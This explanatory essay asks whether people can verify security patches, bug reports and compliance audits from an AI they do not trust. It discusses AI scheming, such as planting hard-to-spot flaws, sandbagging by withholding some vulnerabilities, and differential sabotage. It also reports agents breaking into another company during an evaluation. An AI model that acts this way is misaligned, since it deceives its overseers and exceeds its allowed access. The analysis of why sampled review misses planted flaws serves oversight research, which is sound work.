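# Can people reliably judge AI work on security and standards enforcement without trusting the AI?

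## What does it mean to judge an AI's work on its own terms?

Judging an AI's work on its own terms means examining the work to decide whether to rely on it, rather than asking who built the AI, how it was trained, or how it has behaved so far. AI systems now find security flaws in widely used software and write repairs for them, and some proposals for getting through the arrival of powerful AI would also have them check whether AI developers keep to safety standards. People who can examine such work well could use an AI before anyone has established whether it deserves trust.

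How well someone can judge an AI's work without trusting the AI depends on what the AI hands over. Suppose an AI studies a program and returns a file that it claims will crash the program when opened. An engineer opens the file on an isolated machine. If the program crashes, she knows the claim was true, whatever she thinks of the AI. The file is a witness, a piece of evidence that settles a claim once somebody checks it. Now suppose the AI returns only the claim that the program is secure. The engineer can reread the code and run more tests, but a flaw may still remain in a part of the code that neither she nor the AI understood. "The program is secure" is a clean verdict, a claim that something contains no flaw or no breach of a rule, and there is usually no short witness for such claims.

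Both situations arose in 2026 with the Firefox web browser. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.6 look for flaws in the browser, and by Anthropic's account, the model reported a memory error after twenty minutes. One researcher reproduced the error on a separate virtual machine running the latest release, and two colleagues confirmed it. The team then filed a report with Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* stresses that the reports came with minimal test cases, which let the maintainers quickly reproduce each problem themselves. They began merging fixes within hours.

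No such test case exists for the claim that Firefox is now secure. In April Mozilla shipped fixes for 423 security bugs, 271 of which it credits to a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. But in May its engineers wrote in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that they "haven’t bottomed on all the latent bugs".

### Output and process

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith names these two ways of judging in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). His essay is about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, but the distinction is general. Suppose a process P produces an output O, and somebody wants to know whether O has a property X. An evaluation is output-focused to the extent that it looks at O and process-focused to the extent that it looks at P. For example, a reader might want to know whether a string theory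 textbook written by some professors is accurate and up to date. The reader can work through the book and try to understand its claims, which is output-focused, or look into the professors' reputations and the book's peer review, which is process-focused. The process-focused route is not inferior, and it is the only one available to most people who pick up a string theory textbook.

The property X is easy to overlook, but it matters because the same output can be easy to judge for one property and hard to judge for another. An input that crashes a program proves that the program crashes, but not that an attacker could exploit the crash. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, who used Claude to search open-source software for flaws in early 2026, had to sort the crashes that mattered from the ones that did not. Anthropic's Firefox work produced 112 reports, and Mozilla issued 22 CVEs (entries in the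 public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) for the security-sensitive bugs among them. The other 90 were also real bugs, but anyone who assumed that every reported bug was a security hole would have been wrong about four times in five.

People rarely judge by output alone. In Carlsmith's example, a murder suspect called Bob gives a police investigator a detailed and coherent account of what he was doing on the night of the murder. She believes him partly because of the detail and coherence, and partly because she doubts he could invent a false story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, and the same story would be much weaker evidence that he was telling the truth.

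Suppose nine in ten innocent suspects would tell a story as good as Bob's, but only one in ten guilty suspects could. Hearing the story then multiplies the odds of innocence by nine. If nine in ten guilty suspects could tell it, the same story would leave the odds unchanged. So how much a convincing output should count depends on how often a bad producer could make an equally convincing one, which is a fact about producers. The investigator can check whether the restaurant has Bob on camera. This is usually better evidence because Bob did not control the camera, but she is still relying on something about where her evidence came from.

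Carlsmith doubts that pure output-focused evaluation is common. His best candidate is factoring. Someone who asks for the two prime factors of a large number can multiply the answers together and check the product. For numbers of a reasonable size, a wrong answer will fail this check however clever its source is. He contrasts this with testing a solar cell. Engineers have standard tests that seem to examine the cell directly, but an arbitrarily powerful adversary might build one that passes every test and still doesn't work as intended. Trusting the tests therefore involves assuming that an ordinary company made the cell.

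A file that crashes a program is close to the factoring example, at least for the claim that the program crashes. An AI's written argument that a piece of code is safe is much closer to Bob's alibi. Mozilla's handling of the Firefox reports had elements of both. After discussing how each side worked and seeing a few bugs that Anthropic had validated by hand, a Mozilla researcher encouraged Anthropic's team to send in everything without validating each finding first. That decision presumably rested on what Mozilla had learned about the source, but Mozilla still used the test case to judge each bug.

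People reviewing each other's work rely on the same mixture of reading and trust, though less visibly. As Carlsmith points out, a researcher reading a colleague's paper generally has good reason to think that the colleague was trying to get it right. Without that reason, the reviewer has to rely more on the reading itself. Any argument from the past success of human review in software or science therefore calls for caution, because that success came from reading combined with a fair amount of justified trust in the author, and we can't tell from the success alone how much the reading contributed.

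In his third example, an employer reviews an employee's code. The review may catch innocent mistakes but miss bugs the employee deliberately hid. The evaluation as a whole works if the employer also has solid grounds for thinking the employee isn't hiding anything. Without those grounds, it fails, and she may not be able to tell that from the review itself.

With an AI in the employee's place, the worry has a standard vocabulary. A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Scheming is an AI's deliberate deception of its overseers in pursuit of such aims. Scheming is the hard case for a reviewer, and Carlsmith argues that it calls for higher standards of evaluation, since a saboteur can choose flaws for being difficult to notice over a long period. (Physics and biology, he notes, have a good record of telling sound work from unsound, but they built it up without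 having to withstand much active sabotage.)

Financial auditors face a version of this problem. *AS 1101* (2010), a standard from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees company auditors, requires auditors to obtain "reasonable assurance" that accounts contain no material misstatement "due to error or fraud".

An AI that isn't scheming can also produce bad work that looks good. It may appeal to the reviewer's biases, which Carlsmith calls sycophancy, or cheat on the check, for instance by bypassing the tests its code is supposed to pass. Sometimes the reviewer cannot tell whether the output is good.

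Judging work without trusting the AI means using a check that would catch bad work even if the AI were trying to get it through. Such a check assumes nothing about the AI's aims, but it must still assume something about its abilities, as the solar cell example shows. A check that works against a saboteur with the skill of a strong human programmer may fail against a much better one, so a claim that people can check an AI's work needs to specify how capable the AI is. Carlsmith is mostly concerned with AIs about as good as top human experts.

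### Security work and standards enforcement

Security work here covers finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that let someone do what the owner did not permit), writing patches and reviewing code. A good vulnerability report from an AI includes what a reader needs to check it. According to Anthropic, the Firefox team named minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches as the parts of the submissions that mattered for trusting them. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory corruption, where a program reads or writes memory that it should not touch, because crashes and standard detection tools make such errors fairly easy to confirm. Logic errors are harder to confirm because the program keeps running, and someone has to work out that its behavior is wrong.

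A patch is a change to software meant to remove a flaw, and the person checking it must establish at least that the flaw is gone and that the program still does what it did before. In its experiments with AI-written patches, Anthropic used tools it had built to try to trigger the original bug again after the fix, and separately ran the program's test suite to see whether anything else had broken. It advises maintainers to scrutinize AI-written patches as they would any outside contributor's, and does not claim that a patch is ready to use because it passes both checks.

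A code reviewer reads code, often new code, and either objects to something in it or approves it. When a reviewer objects, others can look at the line in question. Approval means the reviewer found no problems, and even thorough testing may not confirm that there are none. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in CGIF, a library for handling GIF images, that tests could have missed even if they exercised every line and branch of the code, because only a very specific sequence of operations triggered it.

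Standards enforcement means checking whether an organisation or system follows a set rule, and acting on the result. An AI could help gather the facts, apply the rule to them, and report breaches or compliance. Practitioners who do this for products and management systems call it conformity assessment. The International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary (ISO, 2020) has a similar sequence of selection, determination, review, decision and attestation.

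Suppose a rule requires AI developers to have outsiders test each new model before release. An AI inspector collects release dates and testing records, decides whether what it finds counts as outside testing, and writes a report. It could go wrong at any of these steps. For example, the records might be incomplete, or the inspector might count contractors as outsiders even though the developer paid and supervised them. If the report includes the inspector's reasons, a careful reader has a fair chance of spotting the mistake about the contractors. But the reader has almost no chance of noticing a missing record from the report alone, and has to check the developer's files to find it.

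Even having the files may not be enough. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, notes that an auditor can fail to recognise a misstatement in a document she examines, in which case examining every document would not help.

### What "reliably" means

A checker can err by passing bad work (false acceptance) or by rejecting good work (false rejection). Auditors call these incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad work that the checker passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of good work that it rejects. Neither rate means much alone, because a checker can get a false rejection rate of zero by approving everything, or a false acceptance rate of zero by approving nothing.

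Real checkers accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other, sometimes on purpose. Mozilla's engineers rate a bug as high severity when it shows certain symptoms, such as particular kinds of memory error, and generally don't build an attack to confirm that it is dangerous. They assume that someone could exploit it with enough effort. This makes them less likely to dismiss a dangerous bug, but they sometimes do extra work because they treat a harmless one as dangerous. The consequences differ when the claim is "this code is secure", because wrongly accepting it leaves open a hole that people now believe they have closed. Mozilla's engineers also recall that until recently AI-generated bug reports were often plausible but wrong, and answering them took much longer than producing them, so maintainers spent a lot of effort even on the ones they correctly rejected.

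Measuring either rate requires some independent knowledge of which work was good. Suppose a reviewer passes ninety of a hundred AI-written patches. The reviewer did not recognise any bad patches among the ninety, so the reviewer's records cannot show how many there are. A second reviewer will find some of them, but not the ones whose flaws neither reviewer can recognise.

Every old security bug found in Firefox got past decades of review and automated testing, which is solid evidence that false acceptance happens. These discoveries don't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many such bugs remain.

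Testing checkers on work where somebody already knows the answer gets around this problem. Carlsmith suggests using fields with an established ground truth, or planting mistakes and seeing whether people find them. For example, an experimenter who plants ten flaws in a program can count how many the reviewers miss. Carlsmith proposes these tests for scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone, but they suit unaided reviewers just as well.

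False rejection is hard to measure because it requires code known to be good, and calling code good is itself a judgment that it has no flaws. Experimenters generally have to use code with no known flaws, so they sometimes mark a reviewer down for a false alarm when the reviewer has found a real flaw. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than programmers' accidental mistakes, and there is no particular reason to expect them to resemble the flaws a scheming AI would choose.

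## Why would it matter if people could check the work of an AI they do not trust?

If people could reliably check the work of an AI they do not trust, they could use AIs to reduce the dangers of AI before anyone has solved the harder problem of finding out which aims those AIs pursue. In essays from 2022 and 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, imagines a period when companies can run a great many AIs of roughly human ability. Some would do threat assessment, studying whether other AI systems are dangerous and building a case that could persuade governments. Others would monitor developers' compliance with safety standards and help enforce those standards. AIs might also find and patch security holes so well that defenders gain an advantage over attackers and can contain even extremely capable AIs.

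This work wouldn't have to keep pace forever with efforts to make AI more capable. Karnofsky thinks one decisive demonstration of danger might persuade governments to adopt a strict monitoring regime.

But he places all of this in the second of two stages. In the first, developers obtain AIs that are both powerful and safe, which he thinks could be easy or extremely hard. He therefore assumes that the AIs that patch the holes and inspect the developers are safe. This leaves open what happens if they aren't, or if nobody can tell whether they are.

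People can use much of an AI's security work without trusting the AI, because a file that crashes a program does so no matter who found it. They can also check some of its threat assessments. If the AI reports that another system deceives its users under certain conditions, researchers can recreate those conditions and see whether it does. If it reports that the other system is safe, they have only the word of a source they don't trust. The same is true of monitoring. A report that a developer broke the rules can point to records, but a report that a developer is keeping to them is harder to check.

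Karnofsky expects safe AIs to outnumber dangerous ones and to use their numbers to contain them. This larger hope fails if people can only check the work of AIs they do not trust, because checking an AI's patches does not make the AI safe.

Carlsmith relies less on the AIs being safe from the start. He calls the broader project "AI for AI safety", which is also the title of his 2025 essay about it. The term covers any strategy that relies centrally on AI labor to improve how humanity handles the alignment problem, without first requiring human researchers to make radical progress on alignment. Better cybersecurity would make it harder for a rogue AI to copy itself out of its developer's control or break into other people's computers. AIs could also help build monitoring mechanisms into chips and develop inspection methods that protect a developer's secrets. He sees a race between two feedback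 loops. In one, AIs speed up the development of more capable AIs, and in the other, they improve people's ability to make such systems safe or to hold off building them.

Carlsmith quotes an objection from Leahy and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that people must achieve alignment before they can use AIs safely and effectively, and that plans to have AIs do the work leave out who will put in the effort to align them. Output-focused evaluation is one possible answer, because people who can verify the work may not need to align the AI first.

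Carlsmith calls the period when this could happen a "sweet spot". During it, AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically, but precautions are good enough that disempowering humanity isn't an option for them. The definition doesn't mention the AIs' motives. He doesn't claim that there will be a sweet spot, or that it will last long enough to be useful.

### The argument

The case for using the work of an untrusted AI rests on four premises:

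1. The work is useful enough to matter.
2. People can tell good work from bad by examining it.
3. They can afford to examine it.
4. Producing the work does no serious harm.

If all four are true of the same work, people can benefit from that work without knowing whether the AI is misaligned. Being able to check some of the work AIs do would help little if the important work were hard to check.

### Is checkable work useful enough?

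Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that no AI work is both checkable and powerful enough for a "pivotal act", an action big enough to stop the next AI project from destroying the world. In item 29 of his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he argues that people can't inspect an AI's output and determine whether its consequences will be good, because those consequences depend on the real world, which people only partly understand.

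In item 30, Yudkowsky also argues that there is no pivotal output that people can check first and then safely use to save the world. He reasons that if a pivotal act is something people can't already do, the AI must have worked out something they don't know, so they can't use their own knowledge to trace everything the act will lead to. He adds that an AI whose actions people could fully trace would be much weaker than humans in that domain.

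The dilemma doesn't seem to apply to every kind of output, because people can often confirm things they could not have found themselves, such as the factors of a large number or a file that crashes a browser.

Yudkowsky's argument is about tracing *all* the results, so it is much stronger when the distant results matter. Suppose an AI designs an inspection regime for AI developers. How well the regime works depends on how companies and governments respond to it over several years, and an expert who reads the design carefully will still have to guess how they will respond.

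Alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputes the focus on pivotal acts. In a 2022 passage that Carlsmith quotes, he says no particular act needs to be pivotal in order to greatly reduce the risk, and that looking for one leads to unrealistic pictures of what AI companies should do. Carlsmith calls the alternative a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", in which many people and AI systems each make improvements that would look unremarkable on their own.

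This is a good reply to the claim that each output has to save the world, but it does not establish that the modest outputs add up to enough. In security, fixing half the flaws in a program doesn't make it half as easy to break into, because an attacker may need only one of the flaws that remain. The fixes may still make the attacker's search longer, and Karnofsky argues that even imperfect security would help a lot if it meant that stealing a dangerous AI took months.

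Finding a flaw also helps only if somebody fixes it. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points out that software vendors control when patches come out. If defenders can find flaws in old software but can't reliably patch them, attackers will concentrate there. The essay's fallback is AI that scans incoming data and blocks attacks before they reach the vulnerable program, which would be valuable but less transformative. On the Dailydave mailing list in November 2025, the security researcher Dave Aitel doubted that patching could solve the problem. A contributor called chris replied that he had been moving toward regulation, which he found hard and dull but which scales, unlike the alternatives.

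That makes standards enforcement look more useful, and Karnofsky has a similarly modest view of what standards need to achieve. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that people should be able to agree on measuring an AI system's risk before deploying it, whatever risk they worry about most. He expects early standards to be easy to game, but thinks they would still change what companies do, for instance by making it embarrassing or expensive to release a system that nobody can show to be safe.

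The premise that AI work would be useful seems plausible for security, at least for software whose owners will install the fixes. Mozilla has already shipped hundreds of fixes for flaws that an AI found. But nothing so far has shifted the balance between attack and defence nearly as much as Karnofsky hoped.

### Can people tell good work from bad?

The first appendix of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research considers whether the same failure modes apply to other uses of AI. He is generally less worried that people will fail to evaluate the work in those cases than in alignment research, and gives cybersecurity, forecasting and chip monitoring as examples. He adds that an AI will also find it harder to get away with sabotaging work that people can evaluate well.

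His reason is that alignment research is unusually hard to judge. He distinguishes three kinds of work: tasks where people only have to see whether a number went up; "normal science", where they can run experiments or check the mathematics; and conceptual research, where they mostly have to think about it. Some alignment research is conceptual, like philosophy and futurism, where humanity has a poor record of reaching agreement.

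Experts may disagree about whether an AI's alignment research is any good. In Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), he and Soares, of MIRI, tried to name an observation that would change one of their minds. Karnofsky suggested AIs producing alignment papers about as impressive as the weaker entries on a list he drew up. Soares wasn't sure this would give a clear signal, because people had often placed hope in alignment work that he considered obviously hopeless. Karnofsky conceded that if he found the AIs' papers impressive and Soares didn't, each would think that events had supported him, or at least not counted against him.

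Two engineers are unlikely to end up in this position over whether a file crashes a browser, but they easily could over whether a developer's safety measures are "adequate". So knowing that a task is security work or standards enforcement isn't enough to tell how easy it is to judge. An AI that compares a release date with the date on a test report is doing something close to bookkeeping. If it argues that a new model would be dangerous in circumstances nobody can safely create, it is doing conceptual research, and people will have to judge that work as conceptual research.

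Karnofsky's more recent advice to human researchers also favors the easier kind of task. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he lists 39 safety projects, and the interviewers stress how many now have clear goals and deliverables. Clear deliverables would presumably also help anyone checking an AI's work.

Even the easy tasks carry a risk that Carlsmith calls "differential sabotage", in which a power-seeking AI does good work in general but bad work on tasks that would improve safety. A company might use an AI to write billing software for a year, with excellent results, and then ask it to secure the computers that hold the company's most advanced models. The AI's record on billing software would be weak evidence about its security work, so reviewers would have to judge that work almost entirely by reading and testing it.

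### Can they afford to?

Much of the appeal of AI labor is that there could be so much of it, but somebody has to check it. People disagree about whether checking work is generally easier than doing it. Even if it is, checking can cost too much.

Suppose an AI writes 100 patches, and 90 are good. Each good patch saves engineers 20 hours, and checking any patch takes 2 hours. If reviewers wrongly reject 9 of the good patches, the 81 they accept save 1,620 hours. Checking all 100 takes 200 hours, so the net saving is 1,420 hours.

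Suppose they also accept one of the ten bad patches. If that patch breaks a menu, the company still comes out ahead. If it opens a widely used program to attackers, the damage could easily exceed 1,420 hours of work, and the company would have been better off without the AI. Ordinary bad patches tend to do minor damage like breaking a menu, but a saboteur would aim to let attackers in. So even if reviewers make the same errors in both cases, a false acceptance rate that is low enough for careless work can be far too high for hostile work.

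Reviewers could save time by examining only a sample. Karnofsky suggests something similar for AI "watchdogs", which developers would train to argue that other AIs are dangerous while people closely examined a random selection of the arguments. Sampling is a sensible way to measure how often the watchdogs argue badly and to discourage them from doing so, but it would probably miss a single planted flaw. Someone who examines one patch in every hundred has a 99% chance of never opening the flawed one.

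Time may also be short. Karnofsky takes seriously an analysis by the researcher Tom Davidson, which implies that far more capable AIs could follow AIs of roughly human ability within months. He notes that AIs could do a great deal of work in that time, but human reviewers would get through much less. Carlsmith suggests that automated research could continue while people evaluate its results and step in only if they find a problem. Reviewers then wouldn't hold up the research, though they would still need as many hours. This approach suits research better than repairs, because a company that installs patches before anyone has checked them is trusting the AI.

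Whether it is practical for people to check an AI's work depends on how long the check takes and how much harm a missed flaw could do. Checking looks manageable for bug reports that come with a quick test. This is much less clear for patches to critical software, because checking each one thoroughly might use up most of the time the AI saved.

### Does producing the work do harm?

The most straightforward harm is that good security work also helps attackers. Schneier (2026) quotes someone who found that AI agents could find an exploit from a rough idea of what it was about, and that he could have used it well before the public patch came out. A vulnerability report can therefore be accurate, pass every check and still do damage if word of it gets out early. The people checking it have to keep it secret, and they need a fix soon.

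Carlsmith's list of technologies includes offensive cyber techniques for shutting down dangerous projects, and he thinks that using AIs for military enforcement could be unusually dangerous. An AI with the means to stop a rogue developer could also use them against other people.

Soares's deeper objection is that the ability to do valuable research brings danger with it. His argument in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* begins with "convergent instrumental subgoals", aims that help with almost any other aim, such as acquiring resources, keeping options open and avoiding being switched off. Both men agree that a powerful AI is dangerous if it pursues these and does not reliably avoid obviously unacceptable actions, like releasing a bioweapon.

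To make the disagreement concrete, they imagine training an AI purely to imitate a human alignment researcher named Alice. Karnofsky chose this setup because it seemed unusually safe. Alice wouldn't release a bioweapon, so a faithful copy of her wouldn't either.

Soares expects it to go wrong anyway. At first the AI can predict Alice from shallow patterns. For example, she examines one part of a neural network and then moves on to the next. These patterns stop working when Alice reaches a problem nobody has faced before. To predict her then, the AI has to learn the habits she uses to work through it, such as removing obstacles, gaining a broader understanding, and asking what she is really trying to achieve. These habits appear everywhere in human behavior and carry over well to new situations.

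Alice's decency is harder to learn from the same data. She doesn't murder strangers for their money, but neither would a sensible person who secretly planned to take over the world, because murdering strangers would be a poor way to do it. The training examples therefore do little to distinguish a decent Alice from a prudent one. For this reason, Soares expects the AI to become capable and dangerous well before it becomes reliably safe. Karnofsky reports that Soares was about 85% confident of this.

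Karnofsky answers that a realistic amount of training might be enough to make an AI avoid egregiously awful actions. He also doubts that good research needs so much ambition and self-examination, and can imagine an AI that does excellent alignment research while being "dumb in many ways". Neither man had experimental evidence. Soares said his confidence came from imagining how the scenarios would unfold, and Karnofsky relied on his own sense of how creative work gets done. A later reviewer in the comments found neither side's case decisive, but worried that any imitation good enough to be useful might be too good to be safe.

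*Misalignment and Catastrophe*, a 2024 paper published by MIRI, extends the worry beyond alignment research to hard tasks like novel science. It argues that an AI that can overcome new and varied obstacles will be well described as pursuing goals, and that current training specifies those goals very imprecisely. It also argues that the scale of the projects would make it very difficult to get useful work from a misaligned AI safely.

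Soares's argument is about insights well beyond anything in the training data. He accepts that a shallow imitator could analyze a thousand neurons the way human researchers had analyzed ten. Searching a thousand programs for a familiar kind of memory error seems similar, and if so, his argument gives little reason to fear it. Inventing a new class of attack, or a defence against one, is closer to the work he thinks is dangerous.

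Yudkowsky would object that the routine work that escapes Soares's argument is too weak to matter. If both are right, no AI work both escapes Soares's argument and is strong enough to matter. The 2026 work on Firefox shows that AIs can do valuable and partly checkable security work while people remain in charge, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic combination of the two views. It isn't strong evidence, because finding bugs in a browser falls far short of securing the world against AIs that are better than people at breaking in.

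### What the output doesn't show

Even a perfect check of an AI's output doesn't cover what the AI withheld. Suppose an AI searches a program, finds fifty security flaws and reports forty. Engineers confirm all forty, but nothing in the reports indicates that there are ten more. The AI then has information its owners lack about ten ways into the program.

Researchers call such deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Carlsmith says it remains a problem even for people who can tell good research from bad. He thinks countermeasures are possible, and that whether an AI could get away with sandbagging depends partly on whether developers can train it to do its best on tasks they can check. But it is hard to train an AI to report every flaw if developers don't know how many there are.

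The forty reports are still useful despite the withholding, because fixing those flaws improves the program. But it is dangerous for the owners to take the reports as a sign that the search was thorough and connect the program to something important. An AI inspector could mislead people in the same way by reporting nine small but real breaches of a safety standard and leaving out a large one.

Finished work may also not show what the AI did while producing it. An AI that looks for security flaws needs access to code and to tools for attacking it, and it could use them to copy itself elsewhere or break into other systems. OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Checking the agents' answers afterwards could not have prevented that.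 Yudkowsky thinks a much smarter AI could probably escape people's control just by having them read its output. If he is right, even careful checking is a risk, although Carlsmith's sweet spot excludes AIs that powerful by definition.

Carlsmith's conditions for getting safe research out of a scheming AI reflect these gaps. People would need to check the work robustly, use strong measures against sandbagging, and close off the AI's other dangerous options while it works. He finds the idea scary and would want it to be temporary. Closing off the AI's other options means restricting what it can reach and watching what it does, and both depend on computer security. Karnofsky hoped that AIs would make computers secure enough to contain dangerous AIs, but getting that help from an untrusted AI already requires a fairly secure computer to run it on.

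## Is checking work easier than doing it?

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking one. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute by going through its rows, columns and boxes. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives both sudoku and a website like Instagram as examples. A team of engineers takes years to build such a website, but other people can quickly see whether it works. Factoring is a more extreme case, since recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible (Cook 2024, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*).

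The website example suggests that people can't always leave the hard part of security work and standards enforcement to an AI and do the checking themselves. Someone who scrolls through the website for five minutes learns that it loads and shows pictures, but not whether a stranger could read her private messages.

### Problems with easy checks

Computer scientists have a precise version of the intuition that checking is easier than doing. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the proof's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP, even for enormous grids, because a correctly filled grid proves that the answer is yes. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without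 being given a proof. Everything in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the proof and work out the answer. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are outside P, meaning that their proofs are quick to check but their answers are slow to find, though nobody has proved it.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that people read too much into the idea that NP problems are easier to check than to solve. A problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so the idea doesn't show how many problems have solutions that are easy to check.

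His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since it can just print a word and stop. But no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. Running a program shows that it halts if it stops, but a program still running after a week might stop the next day or never.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will halt. If someone had a checker that was always right, they could write a program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would halt when given its own text. The new program would run forever if the answer was yes and stop if the answer was no. Given its own text, it would therefore halt exactly when the checker's answer was that it wouldn't, so the checker would be wrong about at least this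 program.

Readers replied that the example compares two different tasks. Someone writing a program that halts can choose an obvious one, while Wentworth's checker has to handle any program it might be sent. One commenter compared this to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall, which is easy because you can make it twelve inches tall. Judging whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies takes very precise instruments and a precise definition of "tall". But a customer who ordered the pile can avoid that judgment by asking for a taller one.

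Another commenter generalised this, saying that the checker can demand a proof along with the program and reject any pair whose proof is too hard to follow. For example, to check whether a very large number is a semiprime, the product of two primes, the checker may have to factor it, but the check is quick if the producer supplies the two primes. Similarly, many sites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages consist of, and accept only a simpler format because it's hard to tell whether a given piece of HTML is harmless.

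A checker who rejects any work she can't follow will reject some good work, which is usually a good trade when the work could be dangerous. But this approach requires good work to exist in a form she can follow, and a repair to an old, tangled operating system may have no simple version. It also doesn't stop her from approving work that she wrongly believes she understands.

A producer who wants to deceive her will aim for that second result, so asking for another try also gives it another chance to fool her. A defender of Wentworth's post argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a problem carried a death sentence. The commenter with the sand pile replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that threat either, and that people can delegate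 work as long as fraud has a meaningful chance of being caught.

How well that answer works depends on how much harm a single miss could do. A meaningful risk of detection may keep an employee honest if she fears losing her job, but it is much less reassuring to someone deciding whether to install a particular patch on the computers that run a power grid.

### Wentworth and Christiano

In 2024 Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which tries to trace most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano to a single difference. His best guess is that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy. If it is, delegating alignment work to AIs makes sense. Wentworth expects the delegated work to be bad in ways that the people who requested it won't notice, because they don't know what to look for.

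Much of his evidence comes from objects in his own house. He thinks that if he researched his keyboard, carpet, desk or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find a fault that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. For example, he has often sat at a desk until his neck was sore before realizing that the screen had kept it at an awkward angle.

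Wentworth tested one such example, the portable air conditioner with a single hose. This kind of machine blows air out of the room, which draws warm air in from elsewhere, and he thinks buyers overlook how much cooling they lose. He announced the experiment in advance, in *Preregistration* (2022), and compared one hose with two. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports that in a control run with the machine off, the room got nowhere near the outdoor temperature within an hour, perhaps because the neighbouring rooms kept it cool. Compared with that control, the machine on high fan cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two. One reader still called the results inconclusive, because buyers may care more about noise, energy use, or how many days a year one hose isn't enough. So Wentworth was probably right about the lost cooling, but people who had seen the measurements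 could still disagree about which measurement mattered.

Other commenters thought Wentworth's household examples missed the point, because a buyer can tell that a chair is comfortable, a water bottle is watertight and a pepper grinder grinds pepper without being able to make any of them. One reader who shares much of Christiano's outlook objected that Wentworth attacks the claim that checking is *easy*, when the claim in dispute is that checking is *easier than doing*. A refrigerator's hidden faults count against that second claim only if building a better refrigerator would take less work than finding the faults.

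Critics also complained that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano. One pointed out that Christiano thinks it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job, which doesn't fit the view Wentworth attributes to him. Christiano did not reply. According to a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety after he started working for the US government, so his published writings lag behind his current views.

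The same critic accused Wentworth of defending a modest claim, that some properties are hard to check, while relying on the much bolder claim that all or most important ones are. Wentworth answered that he doesn't need the bolder claim, because people can't safely outsource aligning a system if their survival depends on even one property of it that they can't easily check. He suggests that the absence of strategic deception may be one such property.

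This answer carries over well to security. Good documentation and fast code don't compensate for a hole that lets attackers in, whereas someone can put up with an uncomfortable chair that is otherwise well made. Wentworth imagines that a contractor sends him a large piece of C code for an app, and he wants to know that it does what he wants and has no security holes. Formal verification is supposed to establish both, but he expects that specifying what he wants precisely enough would take at least as much work as writing the code.

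Several commenters thought talk of NP had confused the debate. Wentworth had argued that choosing the best refrigerator by his own long-term values lies outside NP. One commenter agreed, but said this was because nobody has defined the choice as a computation. More computing power won't help until someone can write down what "best" means, and the same is true of judging whether a developer's safety measures are "adequate".

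Wentworth's critics seem right that checking work is usually easier than doing it. But someone deciding whether to use an untrusted AI's work also needs the check to be good enough. Examining a browser for security holes might take a tenth of the effort of writing the browser and still miss an important hole.

### Witnesses and clean verdicts

The commenter with the sand pile conceded that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem. But he argued that in practice it is quite easy to verify a correct claim that the code has one, and that AIs could make such claims about each other's work. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the same argument in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says people aren't very good at finding all the bugs in a program, but if a language model points to a possible bug, he can judge whether it is real much more easily than he could have found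 it.

Another reader asked how the cycle of the AI reporting problems and people fixing them would end. People eventually want to hear that the code does exactly what they intended, but they have no easy way to check that.

A single input can prove that a program has a flaw, because the claim means only that at least one input makes the program misbehave. The claim that a program has no flaw covers every possible input, so it can't be proved by showing that the program handles one of them correctly. The following program, which handles withdrawals from a bank account, shows the difference.

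```
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount <= balance:
        balance = balance - amount
    return balance
```

The program compares the requested amount with the balance and, if the account holds enough, subtracts the amount and returns what is left. Suppose an AI claims that the program has a flaw and offers a balance of 100 and an amount of −50 as a witness. Since −50 is less than 100, the program subtracts it and returns 150, so the customer gains 50 dollars. Anyone can confirm this by running the program once.

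An engineer adds a condition that the amount must be greater than zero. The AI now claims that the program has no flaw. If the balance and the amount are 32-bit numbers, each can take about 4.3 billion values, which makes about 18 quintillion pairs. A computer that tested a million pairs a second would need about 585,000 years to test them all.

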